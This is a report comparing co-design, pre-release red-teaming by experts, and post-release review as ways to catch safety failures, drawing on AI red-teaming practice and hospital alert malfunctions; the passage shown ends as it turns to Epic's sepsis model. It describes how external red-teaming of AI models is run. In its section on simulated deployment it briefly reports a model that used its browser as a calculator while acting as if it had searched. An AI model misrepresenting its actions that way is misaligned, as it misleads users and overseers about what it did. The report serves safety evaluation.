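# Domain practitioners in AI development and in review after release: which catches more safety failures

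## Designing with practitioners, testing with them, and reviewing afterwards: what is compared

Software now advises doctors on treatment, drafts lawyers' filings and flies aircraft for much of a journey. Practitioners (the clinicians, lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers who do this work) know things about it that software developers usually don't. Developers can use that knowledge while deciding what to build, or they can ask practitioners to try to make a nearly finished product fail. Practitioners can also examine what the product does once people rely on it, with or without the developer's help. Experts' time is scarce, so it matters which arrangement catches more of the failures that could hurt someone. No published study appears to have compared two of these arrangements on the same system. The evidence consists of scattered cases that differ in who found the failure, when and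 how they found it, and whether anybody acted on it.

### Four ways to involve practitioners

In co-design, practitioners help decide what a system does and how, while changes are still cheap. For example, nurses and programmers might sketch a medication screen together. If a nurse points out that two drugs with similar names sit next to each other, the programmers can move one before anyone writes code. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, describe co-design as creative cooperation between designers and stakeholders "across the whole span of a design process". The point about cost is an old one in software engineering. Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) cite several researchers who found defects much cheaper to fix during development than once a system is running.

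In specialist red-teaming, domain experts probe a nearly finished AI model for harmful or wrong behaviour before its release. A pharmacist, for example, might try to get a chatbot to recommend two medicines that are dangerous together. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs this testing. The company chooses experts to suit the risks it wants to explore, decides which versions of the model they will see, and gives them an interface and instructions. Afterwards, it sorts their findings and turns some of them into automated tests.

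Post-release review examines a system's outputs or effects after people have begun to use it. For example, a hospital pharmacist might go through last month's drug alerts and notice that one stopped appearing after an update. Post-release review also includes a developer reading user complaints, or a university team testing a product already on sale.

A point-of-use check covers a single output. For example, a lawyer might look up a chatbot's case citation before using it in a filing. If the case is invented, the check can stop that error from doing harm, but it doesn't change the system, so the next lawyer may get the same invented case unless somebody reports it.

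### Timing, power and independence

Practitioners differ in when they examine a product, what they have the power to change, and how independent they are of the developer. These can vary separately, though people who call for "expert involvement" often conflate them. A doctor on the developer's payroll who reads usage logs examines the product late, with a good deal of power to change it but little independence. An academic who tests the same product from outside also examines it late, but with little power to change it and a good deal of independence.

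| Arrangement | When practitioners look | What they can change | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design | Before and during building | In principle anything | Usually low |
| Specialist red-teaming | Shortly before release | Nothing directly; the developer decides what to fix | Partial: often outsiders, but the developer selects and briefs them |
| Post-release review | After release | The system, if the developer reviews; only its local use, if a customer does | Anywhere from none to full |
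| Point-of-use check | At each use | One output | Usually high |

Co-design can in principle give participants power over an AI system, but few of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave them a say in the model itself. The review covered 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and sorted participation into four modes, in which stakeholders are consulted, included, made collaborators, or own the process. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface. Only 8 let them give input on the model, such as which features it used or where its decision thresholds lay, and none let them rule out AI as the solution. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once. The stakeholders were not only practitioners, but the finding affects how to read the cases. If clinicians "took part in design" and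 a dangerous prediction still got through, they may never have had a say over the predictions. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving affected communities far more power, including veto rights at checkpoints throughout a system's life. The proposal came out of four workshops with twenty participants, and the paper does not measure whether it catches more failures.

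People who review a system after release also differ in what they can change. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can modify a medical AI system in response to an audit, whereas a hospital can only limit the risk locally, for instance by not using the tool for patients on whom it performs badly. The paper also distinguishes a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong whenever certain conditions hold. A doctor checking one output can find an error at most, because identifying a failure mode requires comparing many outputs.

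Red-teaming differs from co-design, although both come before release, because the developer has largely settled what the product is for and how it works by the time red-teamers get access. A pharmacist on a red team can report that a chatbot gives bad advice on doses but has no say in whether it should give such advice at all. Red-teaming also differs from an audit after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous evaluation by a third party against relevant standards, plus verification of the developer's own safety claims, with deep access to non-public information. Red-teamers generally work to the developer's brief, on a version that may differ from the one the public gets, and without records of real use. Ahmad and colleagues do count independent assessment among the aims of external red-teaming, and they also apply the term to tests on models already released.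 This report uses it only for tests before release, as a convention to keep the timing clear.

### The catch rate and its missing denominator

The natural measure for comparing these arrangements is the catch rate:

catch rate = failures the method finds ÷ all failures present

Testers who find 20 of a system's 50 failures have a catch rate of 40%. The total of 50 is hard to establish because it includes failures that nobody has noticed. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) state in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that nobody can say how many defects a system has until people have used it. Even then, the known total grows as people find more.

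Software companies work around this with a proxy called defect removal efficiency. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) describes how a company records the defects it finds during development, then adds those that customers report in the first 90 days after release. If developers found and repaired 85 and customers reported 15, the efficiency is 85%. Defects that customers miss make the developer's testing look better than it was. If another 20 defects were present but unreported, the true figure would be 85 out of 120, or 71%.

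Failures caught after release are also better recorded than those caught during design. When the nurse in the earlier example got the two drug names moved apart, the only record was perhaps a line in some meeting notes. Capers Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, complains that many companies do not start counting bugs until testing begins, which leaves defects in requirements and design invisible or under-reported. Escaped failures, those first noticed or first acted on after release, get incident reports and journal articles (investigators have catalogued 68 malfunctions of hospital alerts, for example). A tally of published failures will therefore favour post-release review, whatever the true catch rates are, so it cannot settle the comparison. Nor does the gap in the records show that co-design made a large number of unrecorded catches.

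Finding a failure is also different from acting on it. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter in a textbook on software quality, reports that testers had already found some of the defects in delivered software, but nobody repaired them in time. If testers find 40 of 50 failures and the developer fixes 25, the catch rate is 80%, but users still meet half the failures. Known failures can go unaddressed within a company or because warnings don't pass between institutions. For example, a test pilot's warning about MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not reach the regulator. Ahmad and colleagues accept the point for their own field, writing that red-teaming needs externally specified thresholds and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. When a failure reaches users, it helps to know whether the testers missed it or the organisation overrode them, because more testers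 would help only if they had missed it.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure before release

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of uses. One test conversation misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses, a team that runs 5,000 test conversations has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^5,000). For a 95% chance, the team would need about 30,000 conversations. After release, at a million uses a day, the same failure happens about 100 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this formula in which every query has its own probability. It describes the same mismatch of scale, with test sets of hundreds to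 thousands of queries and deployed models that process billions a day.

This argument for reviewing after release isn't decisive, because people don't recognise every failure they meet. Many of the 100 people a day who get a wrong answer asked because they didn't know the right one. If one in a thousand of them notices and reports the error, the developer receives a report about every ten days, mixed in with other complaints, and by then roughly 1,000 people have had the wrong answer.

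The useful *p* is therefore the chance that the failure occurs in a given conversation multiplied by the chance that the reader recognises it. Expertise can raise both. Suppose one in a hundred questions put to a medical chatbot concerns a child's dose, and the chatbot gets one in a hundred of those wrong. The failure rate over all questions is 1 in 10,000, as before. A lay tester who asks typical questions and spots one wrong dose in ten has only about a 5% chance of catching the problem in 5,000 conversations. A paediatric pharmacist knows that mistakes tend to involve children's doses, asks only about them and recognises every wrong answer. This raises *p* to 1 in 100, which gives the pharmacist a 95% chance of catching the problem in 300 conversations.

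Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining tests that find no harm. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public benchmark, is very weak evidence about whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, since it is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Kaur calculates that, if a procedure brings out harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one, a single clean trial provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts do in that comparison. Those percentages are illustrative, and Kaur warns that the evidence depends on the difference between them, so an expert who can break every model, safe or unsafe, provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

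Another drawback of aiming the search is that it misses failures elsewhere. The pharmacist's 300 conversations do not show how the chatbot answers a suicidal adult. Experts raise *p* for the failures they think of and lower it for the rest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead took a representative sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. This method doesn't require anyone to guess where failures will occur, but it can still miss rare ones. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the same formula gives about 10%).

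The formula also assumes that *p* is the same in testing as in use, which their results show is not always true. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates were fairly close. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The chance of seeing at least one case in 5,000 test conversations is 8% at the predicted rate and 83% at the actual rate. The team attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Red-teamers working on a special interface or an early version of a model face the same risk.

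### Estimating the faults that nobody found

There is a way to estimate the missing denominator, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In software testing, two groups search the same system separately. Say the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second group has found 6 of the first group's 20, or 30%. If it found the same share of all faults, then its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is

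20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the groups have found 29 different faults (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain. The first group caught an estimated 40% of all the faults, and the second caught 30%.

The estimate is reliable only if the groups search independently and every fault is equally easy to find. If both groups had the same training and try the same obvious things, they might find 10 faults in common instead of 6, and the estimate falls to 30. Having found 25, they would believe that 5 are left when there may be 25 left. The overlap shows only that some faults are easy for people like them to find. Differences in how hard the faults are to find also lower the estimate, even when the groups never speak to each other.

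Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight versions of software requirements documents with known defects, using professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center as inspectors. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. Researchers still use related methods. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies one based on the number of items seen exactly once and exactly twice, and treats the result as a minimum.

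The formula can also overestimate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to count cross-references in a body of mathematics from two lists, references by label and references by name. Writers who use one have little need for the other, so the lists overlapped less than they would by chance, which inflated the estimate. Something similar would happen if a company sent doctors to test medical answers and security engineers to test break-ins. They might find only 2 faults in common, and the formula would give an estimate of 150. The method suits several practitioners who test the same things independently, and it needs a record of who found what. The "select examples" that Ahmad and colleagues say a developer might disclose would not be enough for an outsider to calculate the estimate.

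### Nielsen's 1992 experiment

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) measured, on a small scale, how much expertise raises the chance of finding a fault. The study was done at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company. Evaluators received a printed dialogue in which a customer of a telephone banking system tries to move $1,000 between accounts by pressing keys, and learns only at the end that the function is not available to them. The evaluators had to list everything in the dialogue that would confuse or hinder a user. They were 31 computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double" specialists who knew both usability and telephone interfaces.

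| | Novices | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all 16 problems found by one person | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Average share of the 8 major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Share who noticed that the menu gave each number before its description | 3% | 11% | 71% |

The last row shows that much of the gap between the two groups of specialists came from five problems tied to the telephone or to listening instead of reading. For example, a caller who hears "one for account information" has to remember the number before knowing whether it is the one they want, whereas the order of number and description hardly matters on a screen. The two groups did about equally well on many of the other problems, and more than half of the novices found each of the three worst problems.

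Adding people helped, though less than the detection formula predicts. If each novice had a 22% chance of finding each problem, five novices together should find 71% of the problems. Nielsen's groups of five found 51%, because the novices kept finding the same easy problems. Two or three double specialists found between 81% and 90%, while it took fourteen novices to find more than 75%.

The experiment supports the idea that knowing the particular kind of system raises *p*, but it is indirect evidence about practitioners, because the double specialists were experts in telephone interfaces rather than bank tellers and were looking for awkward design rather than danger. The percentages are, if anything, too high, since the 16 problems include only those that somebody in the study found. Nielsen added six of them to his own list only after reading the evaluators' lists.

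Nielsen also pooled results for six interfaces, three on paper and three running, and looked at problems where something was missing from the interface. On paper, these were harder to find than other problems: a single evaluator found 31% of them, against 35% of problems of all kinds. In running systems they were slightly easier to find, at 30% against 26%. He thinks the likely reason is that a person using a running system gets stuck without the missing piece, whereas a person reading a paper version turns to the next page. The differences are small, and the paper and running interfaces were different systems. Still, co-design often works from sketches, and a group's complaints about a sketch may underrepresent what it leaves out.

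## Hospital alerts: where faults were found, and trials of design with clinicians

When a doctor opens a patient's record or orders a drug, hospital software often shows an alert, such as a warning that the patient is allergic to the drug. Alerts are a common kind of clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Clinicians help write the rules behind the alerts, and other clinicians see the alerts every day. Researchers have collected dozens of faulty alerts and recorded how each fault was found. A few trials have also tested tools that developers designed with clinicians.

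### From a clinical rule to a working alert

An alert usually begins with a clinical expert, who specifies which patients should trigger it, which to leave out and what the message should recommend. An analyst then builds the rule in the record system, translating a phrase like "patients taking heparin" into the system's codes for heparin products. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) found that most organisations keep at least three copies of their record system. The analyst builds the rule in a development copy, moves it to a test copy and, if it works there, moves it to the live copy that staff use for patients.

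Each step can introduce a fault. In one example, an expert wanted an alert for patients on any kind of heparin, a blood thinner, but listed the codes for only one kind, so the alert never appeared for the others. In another, the expert specified a chlamydia-screening reminder correctly, but the analyst typed the wrong minimum age. An analyst may also move a rule to the live system without the list of drugs it depends on. Some organisations have to rebuild every rule by hand in each copy of the system. Some also forbid testing in the live system, which makes it hard to confirm that a rule works there.

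A second doctor reading the heparin specification might have noticed what was missing. The specification for the chlamydia reminder was correct, so someone had to try the finished alert on patients of different ages to find the fault.

### Four faults at one hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed how it failed:

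1. The rule recognised amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.
2. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but no alert was due until they had taken the drug for a year. For the first year, therefore, the fault had no visible effect.
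3. The number of alerts then fell slowly, as some of the earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.
4. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the record system and happened to pick this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a linear model to the periods when the alert was working, allowing for growth over time and fewer alerts at weekends. The model projected 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but the system produced only 23,519, so an estimated 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

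This accident led the team to graph all 201 active alerts. One was a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, but the reminder had abruptly begun to appear less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. The hospital's log of rule changes had no entry for it since 2006, and a second, automatic log was faulty, so the researchers restored old backup tapes. They found that someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake, concerning the child's sex and smoking status. Neither condition specified a value to match, and the system treated both as false for every child. Someone later removed them, again without recording the change.

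The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears. In the fourth case, an outside service that classifies drugs stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a group that includes aspirin). The system then recommended antiplatelet treatment for heart patients already on it.

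| Alert | Estimated effect | Duration | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers' graphs, after the alert had resumed |
| All reminders, after an upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Many users complained at once |
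| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

Users complained quickly about the wrong alerts, but the missing ones went unrecognised for years. Anyone who read a reminder to give a baby boy a mammogram could see that it was wrong. When the thyroid alert stopped appearing, the doctors best placed to notice were those who remembered that the test was due, and they could simply order it. Doctors who had forgotten the test had no cue that anything was wrong.

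Complaints about the antiplatelet alert came quickly, but the teams responsible for it needed several weeks to find the cause and fix it. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that ordinary users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### Sixty-eight faults at fourteen sites

For their larger collection, Wright and colleagues gathered 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. They held 92 interviews at five healthcare organisations, asked for more cases through professional mailing lists, examined logs of how often alerts appeared, and read the comments users at one site typed when dismissing alerts.

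Users reported 37 of the 68 faults. Reviews of the alert logs revealed 17, reviews of users' comments revealed 5, and testing revealed 5. Two more emerged in checks of the data that rules rely on, one in a demonstration, and one during the investigation of a different fault. Most of the user reports seem to have come spontaneously from ordinary clinicians, through help desks, safety reports or direct contact with the people in charge. In this report's terms, practitioners found more than half of the faults after release, without an organised review.

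The causes, with some of the paper's categories merged, were as follows.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in building the rule | 14 | An alert for an inhaled drug also appears for the nasal spray |
| Error in the clinical conception | 11 | The expert lists only one kind of heparin |
| New or changed codes and values | 16 | The system starts storing weight in kilograms instead of pounds |
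| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between copies of the system | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a finished package |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug-classification service stops working after maintenance |
| Message does not match the rule | 3 | The message mentions one list of diagnoses, but the rule also uses another |
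| Accidental switching or editing | 3 | A flu-vaccine reminder stays off because the person who enables it is on leave |

Better clinical design could most directly have prevented the 11 errors of conception. Clinicians did take part in that work, and in the heparin example the clinical expert made the mistake. Wright and colleagues recommend design reviews, flowcharts and teams from several disciplines, so that other people can spot what one expert leaves out. Clinicians might also have noticed some of the building errors and mismatched messages before release, but only by trying the finished alert.

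Of the 68 alerts, 37 were faulty from the day they went live, and the other 31 failed later. No review before release could have found those 31 faults, because they did not yet exist. The paper counts causes and starting dates separately, but new codes, failing services and software upgrades mostly happen after a rule is finished.

Designers can sometimes prepare for such changes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, which had come only as a pill since its approval in 2006. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Once the spray entered the hospital's drug database, it joined the list automatically, so smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the alert.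 One of the researchers checked for this after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook. The researchers recommend that designers consider limiting a rule to drugs that act on the whole body, even if no other form is yet on sale. A pharmacist in a design meeting could well suggest this.

Such precautions can also create new weak points. The designers of the antiplatelet alert at Brigham and Women's used drug classes to make the rule easier to maintain. This was a sensible way to protect it from the kind of change that broke the amiodarone alert, but it made the rule depend on the outside service that later failed.

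### Faults missing from the count

The 68 cases leave out many problems that, according to interviewees, testing had found and staff had corrected before release. Wright and colleagues included such problems only if they involved a defect in the record software, because they were studying malfunctions rather than comparing ways to find them. Users found about half of the 68 cases and testing about 7%, but these figures can't be taken as shares of all faults.

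The exclusion could change the ranking, because nobody knows how many other faults the 14 sites fixed in testing. If they had fixed 20, testing would account for 25 of 88 known faults, or 28%, and users for 42%. If they had fixed 200, testing would account for 76% and users for 14%.

The figures also depend on where the researchers looked. People asked to recall malfunctions tend to remember those that caused complaints, and the log reviews found some malfunctions that the hospitals had not known about. In 33 of the 68 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Since users report unwanted alerts more readily than missing ones, the true share of missing alerts may well be higher.

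Hospital managers also say they depend on users to find faults. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction. When asked how they had found malfunctions, 24 cited user reports, 14 their own use of the system, 9 ongoing tests and 6 reports on alert performance. None was totally confident that existing procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical.

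Users can be the main source of reports and still miss most errors. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff at three hospitals in Sydney, who said that front-line clinicians detect most errors caused by the electronic record. The paper also cites an earlier study of two hospitals, in which researchers found 493 such errors, of which hospital staff had already detected only 13%. Few catch rates are based on a count of total errors, as this one is, although the researchers may have missed some too. The errors were slips that software makes easier, such as choosing the wrong dose from a menu, so the figure may not hold for faulty alerts.

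### Finding faults in the logs

Logs can reveal a missing alert even if no one notices on the screen. Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that used an outside service to check whether scans were appropriate. A fault in the connection stopped all of the service's alerts for four days. No one complained, but an automatic monitor flagged the drop from over 1,000 alerts a day to zero. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert would be harder to detect this way.

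Clinicians' comments are another neglected record. Some hospitals ask users to type a reason when they dismiss an alert. Wright and colleagues describe an alert that recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that needs careful monitoring when it is used to protect a transplanted organ. The alert also appeared for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops, which barely enter the bloodstream. Users left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the fault was found when somebody read them.

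*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic review that combined logs with clinical judgement. The team ranked about 1,500 alerts, all of which interrupt the user's work, by how often hospital staff had bypassed them over six months. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the bypasses. The team showed the most frequently bypassed alerts to a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed and why people ignored it.

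One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and bypasses of it had risen sharply in April 2023. The panel did not recognise the alert, so the team held focus groups. They found no error in the alert's logic. The rise came around the time the clinic ended universal masking for Covid-19, and most of it came from one site. The alert had served infection-control staff until a later change extended it to nurses. Bedside nurses at that site thought the matter was outside their role. Nurses could have raised this objection before the extension if anyone had asked them, but the effect of a new masking policy would have been harder to foresee. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff.

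Ranking alerts by how many times clinicians bypass them is a good way to find those that appear too often, but it is likely to miss alerts that fail to appear, because nobody can bypass them. The amiodarone alert would have moved down the list as its fault got worse and it appeared less often.

### A co-designed alert against a vendor's

Trials of tools designed with clinicians measure whether clinicians used the tool and whether their prescribing changed. These results do not give the share of safety failures caught, because doctors can ignore a faultless alert or follow a faulty one. The trial reports are still useful here because they describe faults in the designs and how the researchers learned of them.

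*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) compared two alerts in 28 primary care clinics in Colorado. Both were meant to get more patients with a certain kind of heart failure onto one of the three beta-blockers with good evidence for treating it. In these patients, the heart pumps out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat (40% or less). For one alert, the team asked clinicians and patients what they needed, designed the alert, and had clinicians test it. The other alert followed the record system vendor's standard specification, with some changes to match the evidence and local practice. The team randomly assigned each clinic to one alert.

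| | Co-designed alert | Vendor's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Times it appeared | 106 | 59 |
| Patients | 61 | 26 |
| Share of alerts adopted | 62% | 29% |
| Share of alerts leading to a prescription | 14% | 0% |

"Adopted" means only that the clinician did something other than dismiss the alert outright. Prescriptions are a more reliable measure because the team checked them against patients' charts. There were 15 prescriptions with the co-designed alert and none with the vendor's.

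The vendor's rules also left out patients who should have triggered the alert. They required both a diagnosis of heart failure and a heart scan showing the weak pumping, while the co-designed alert accepted either the scan or a diagnosis that stated the figure. They excluded some patients taking metoprolol tartrate, who needed to switch because that beta-blocker lacks good evidence for this condition. They also excluded anyone allergic to beta-agonists, a different class of drug from beta-blockers that includes the albuterol in asthma inhalers. Clinicians' feedback in the first month after release led the team to another error in the vendor alert's specification.

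The co-designed alert also had faults. It appeared for two patients whose records listed an allergy to beta-blockers under the abbreviated heading "beta-adrenergic blocking agts". A standard drug vocabulary might have prevented this. Two clinicians also ordered a beta-blocker unintentionally. The easiest way to close the alert was to press "accept", which prepared an order for the drug. The pharmacy processed both orders, but neither patient collected the medicine. The designers had chosen this default in line with published advice on alert design, and Trinkley and colleagues note that changing it might also reduce the number of intended prescriptions. Clinicians had taken part in usability testing of the alert before release, but the two unintended orders were discovered only through a chart review afterwards.

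The team planned a trial of 784 subjects, but the alerts reached only 83 patients. They stopped early after a planned interim check found that the vendor's alert had led to no prescriptions. They also dropped their plan to allow for similarities among patients within a clinic and analysed the alerts as if they were independent, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. The advantage in prescribing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

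It is also unclear how much of that advantage came from consulting local clinicians. Unlike the vendor's alert, the co-designed one displayed the patient's blood pressure and heart rate, which any doctor would want to see before starting a beta-blocker. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that 80% of the design decisions needed no knowledge of the local setting. A vendor could have made most of those decisions by following established design advice and consulting experts elsewhere.

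### Tools designed with clinicians that few clinicians used

A much larger trial, of a tool called EMBED, had a less encouraging result. EMBED was designed to help emergency doctors start patients on buprenorphine, an effective treatment for opioid addiction. Emergency physicians led the research, and others took part in design sessions and focus groups. The tool had no pop-ups, and doctors who chose to open it got help with diagnosis, prescribing, paperwork and referral. Melnick, Nath and colleagues tested it in 21 emergency departments, with 599 doctors and 5,047 patients (*User centered clinical decision support to implement initiation of buprenorphine*, 2022).

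With the tool, 12.5% of patients started buprenorphine, compared with 12.0% under usual care. After adjustment, the odds were 1.22 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 2.43), so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. More doctors prescribed the drug at least once where the tool was available (44.4% compared with 34.0%). Doctors opened the tool for only 9.4% of eligible patients. Of those patients, 62% got buprenorphine, but many of the doctors may have opened the tool because they already intended to prescribe the drug.

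Use was still low several years later. *A Measurement Science Framework to Optimize CDS for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Iscoe, Diniz Hooper and colleagues, 2025) examined records from three emergency departments for 2023 and 2024. By then the system alerted staff to patients who might have an opioid addiction. Staff completed some part of the tool's workflow in 5.0% of the visits in which that alert appeared, and used the tool in 6.5% of those in which they newly ordered buprenorphine.

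Low use of a tool can be evidence that the design work missed a fault. *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* (Mann, Hess and colleagues, 2019) describes a calculator that estimates whether a patient with a sore throat or cough has a bacterial infection, to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. In an earlier study, doctors used the original version in 68% of cases. The team adapted it for 33 clinics in two other health systems. Twelve clinicians talked through simulated cases while using a prototype, others tried it with a simulated patient, and three used it in six real consultations. Six months after release, clinicians were completing the calculator in 17% of cases in one system and 5% in the other.

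The team then interviewed more than 75 clinicians, who described problems that the earlier tests had not revealed. The tool appeared too early in the visit, particularly when a patient had several complaints, and it required too many clicks. Some clinicians had received no training. Others had learned the criteria by using the tool and no longer needed it, a problem that could hardly appear in a test with first-time users.

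This trial comes closer than the others to comparing practitioners before and after release, since both groups examined the same tool. The comparison is still uneven, because the second group was several times larger and had months of experience. The team made what changes it could after the second group's findings, but the tool still did poorly, with rates of 14% and 4% after twelve months.

### Watching prescribers make mistakes

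Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014), in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, used a simulation to look at errors more directly. They worked with drug alerts in use at over 150 medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Two specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) led a team that included doctors, pharmacists and a nurse practitioner, and the team redesigned the alerts on paper over eight months. Twenty prescribers then worked through three invented patient cases with each version, at least two weeks apart. Half of the prescribers used the old alerts first.

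Out of a possible 11 prescribing errors, the median prescriber made 4 with the original alerts and 2 with the redesigned ones. The simulation also exposed faults in the original alerts. When the text did not fit in the alert box, users had to scroll, and 6 of the 20 prescribers missed a total of 19 alerts that were out of sight. Two of the missed alerts were appropriate warnings of critical drug interactions. Two prescribers mistook a "cancel" checkbox for a way to mark the drugs they wanted to order.

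These prescribers had used the live system for an average of seven and a half years, yet Russ and colleagues knew of no earlier report that medication alerts could lead people to cancel a drug they meant to order, or to order one they meant to cancel. Two half-hour sessions with an observer exposed this problem, which years of everyday use had evidently not brought into the research literature.

The redesign introduced faults too. The team had moved the "accept" and "cancel" buttons further apart to prevent accidental clicks, but two prescribers who wanted to go ahead with an order pressed "cancel", perhaps because many programs put "next" in that corner of the screen. Three others could not work out how to override their first alert, because the "accept" button stayed inactive until they entered a reason. The clinicians on the design team had worked on paper for eight months without preventing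 either problem, and other clinicians ran into both as soon as they used a working version.

Those clinicians didn't notice that they were making more mistakes with the old alerts, so asking for their opinions would not have been enough to reveal it. They were more satisfied overall with the new alerts, but their ratings of the alerts' usefulness and of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

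## Sepsis prediction and cancer treatment tools in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk. These tools use formulas that developers fit to the records of past patients. A second doctor can check the rules behind an ordinary hospital alert by reading them, but can rarely tell whether one of these formulas works by reading it. Checking a formula usually requires comparing thousands of its predictions with what later happened to the patients.

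### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose record software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built the model from the pooled records of three health organisations. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on the patient's record at that moment, including any antibiotics. Each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

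Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals were Epic customers, published a large independent test of the model after it had been on the market for about three years and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired the hospitals' committee on machine learning, had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation. He and his colleagues carried out an external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the setting where it was built. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients.

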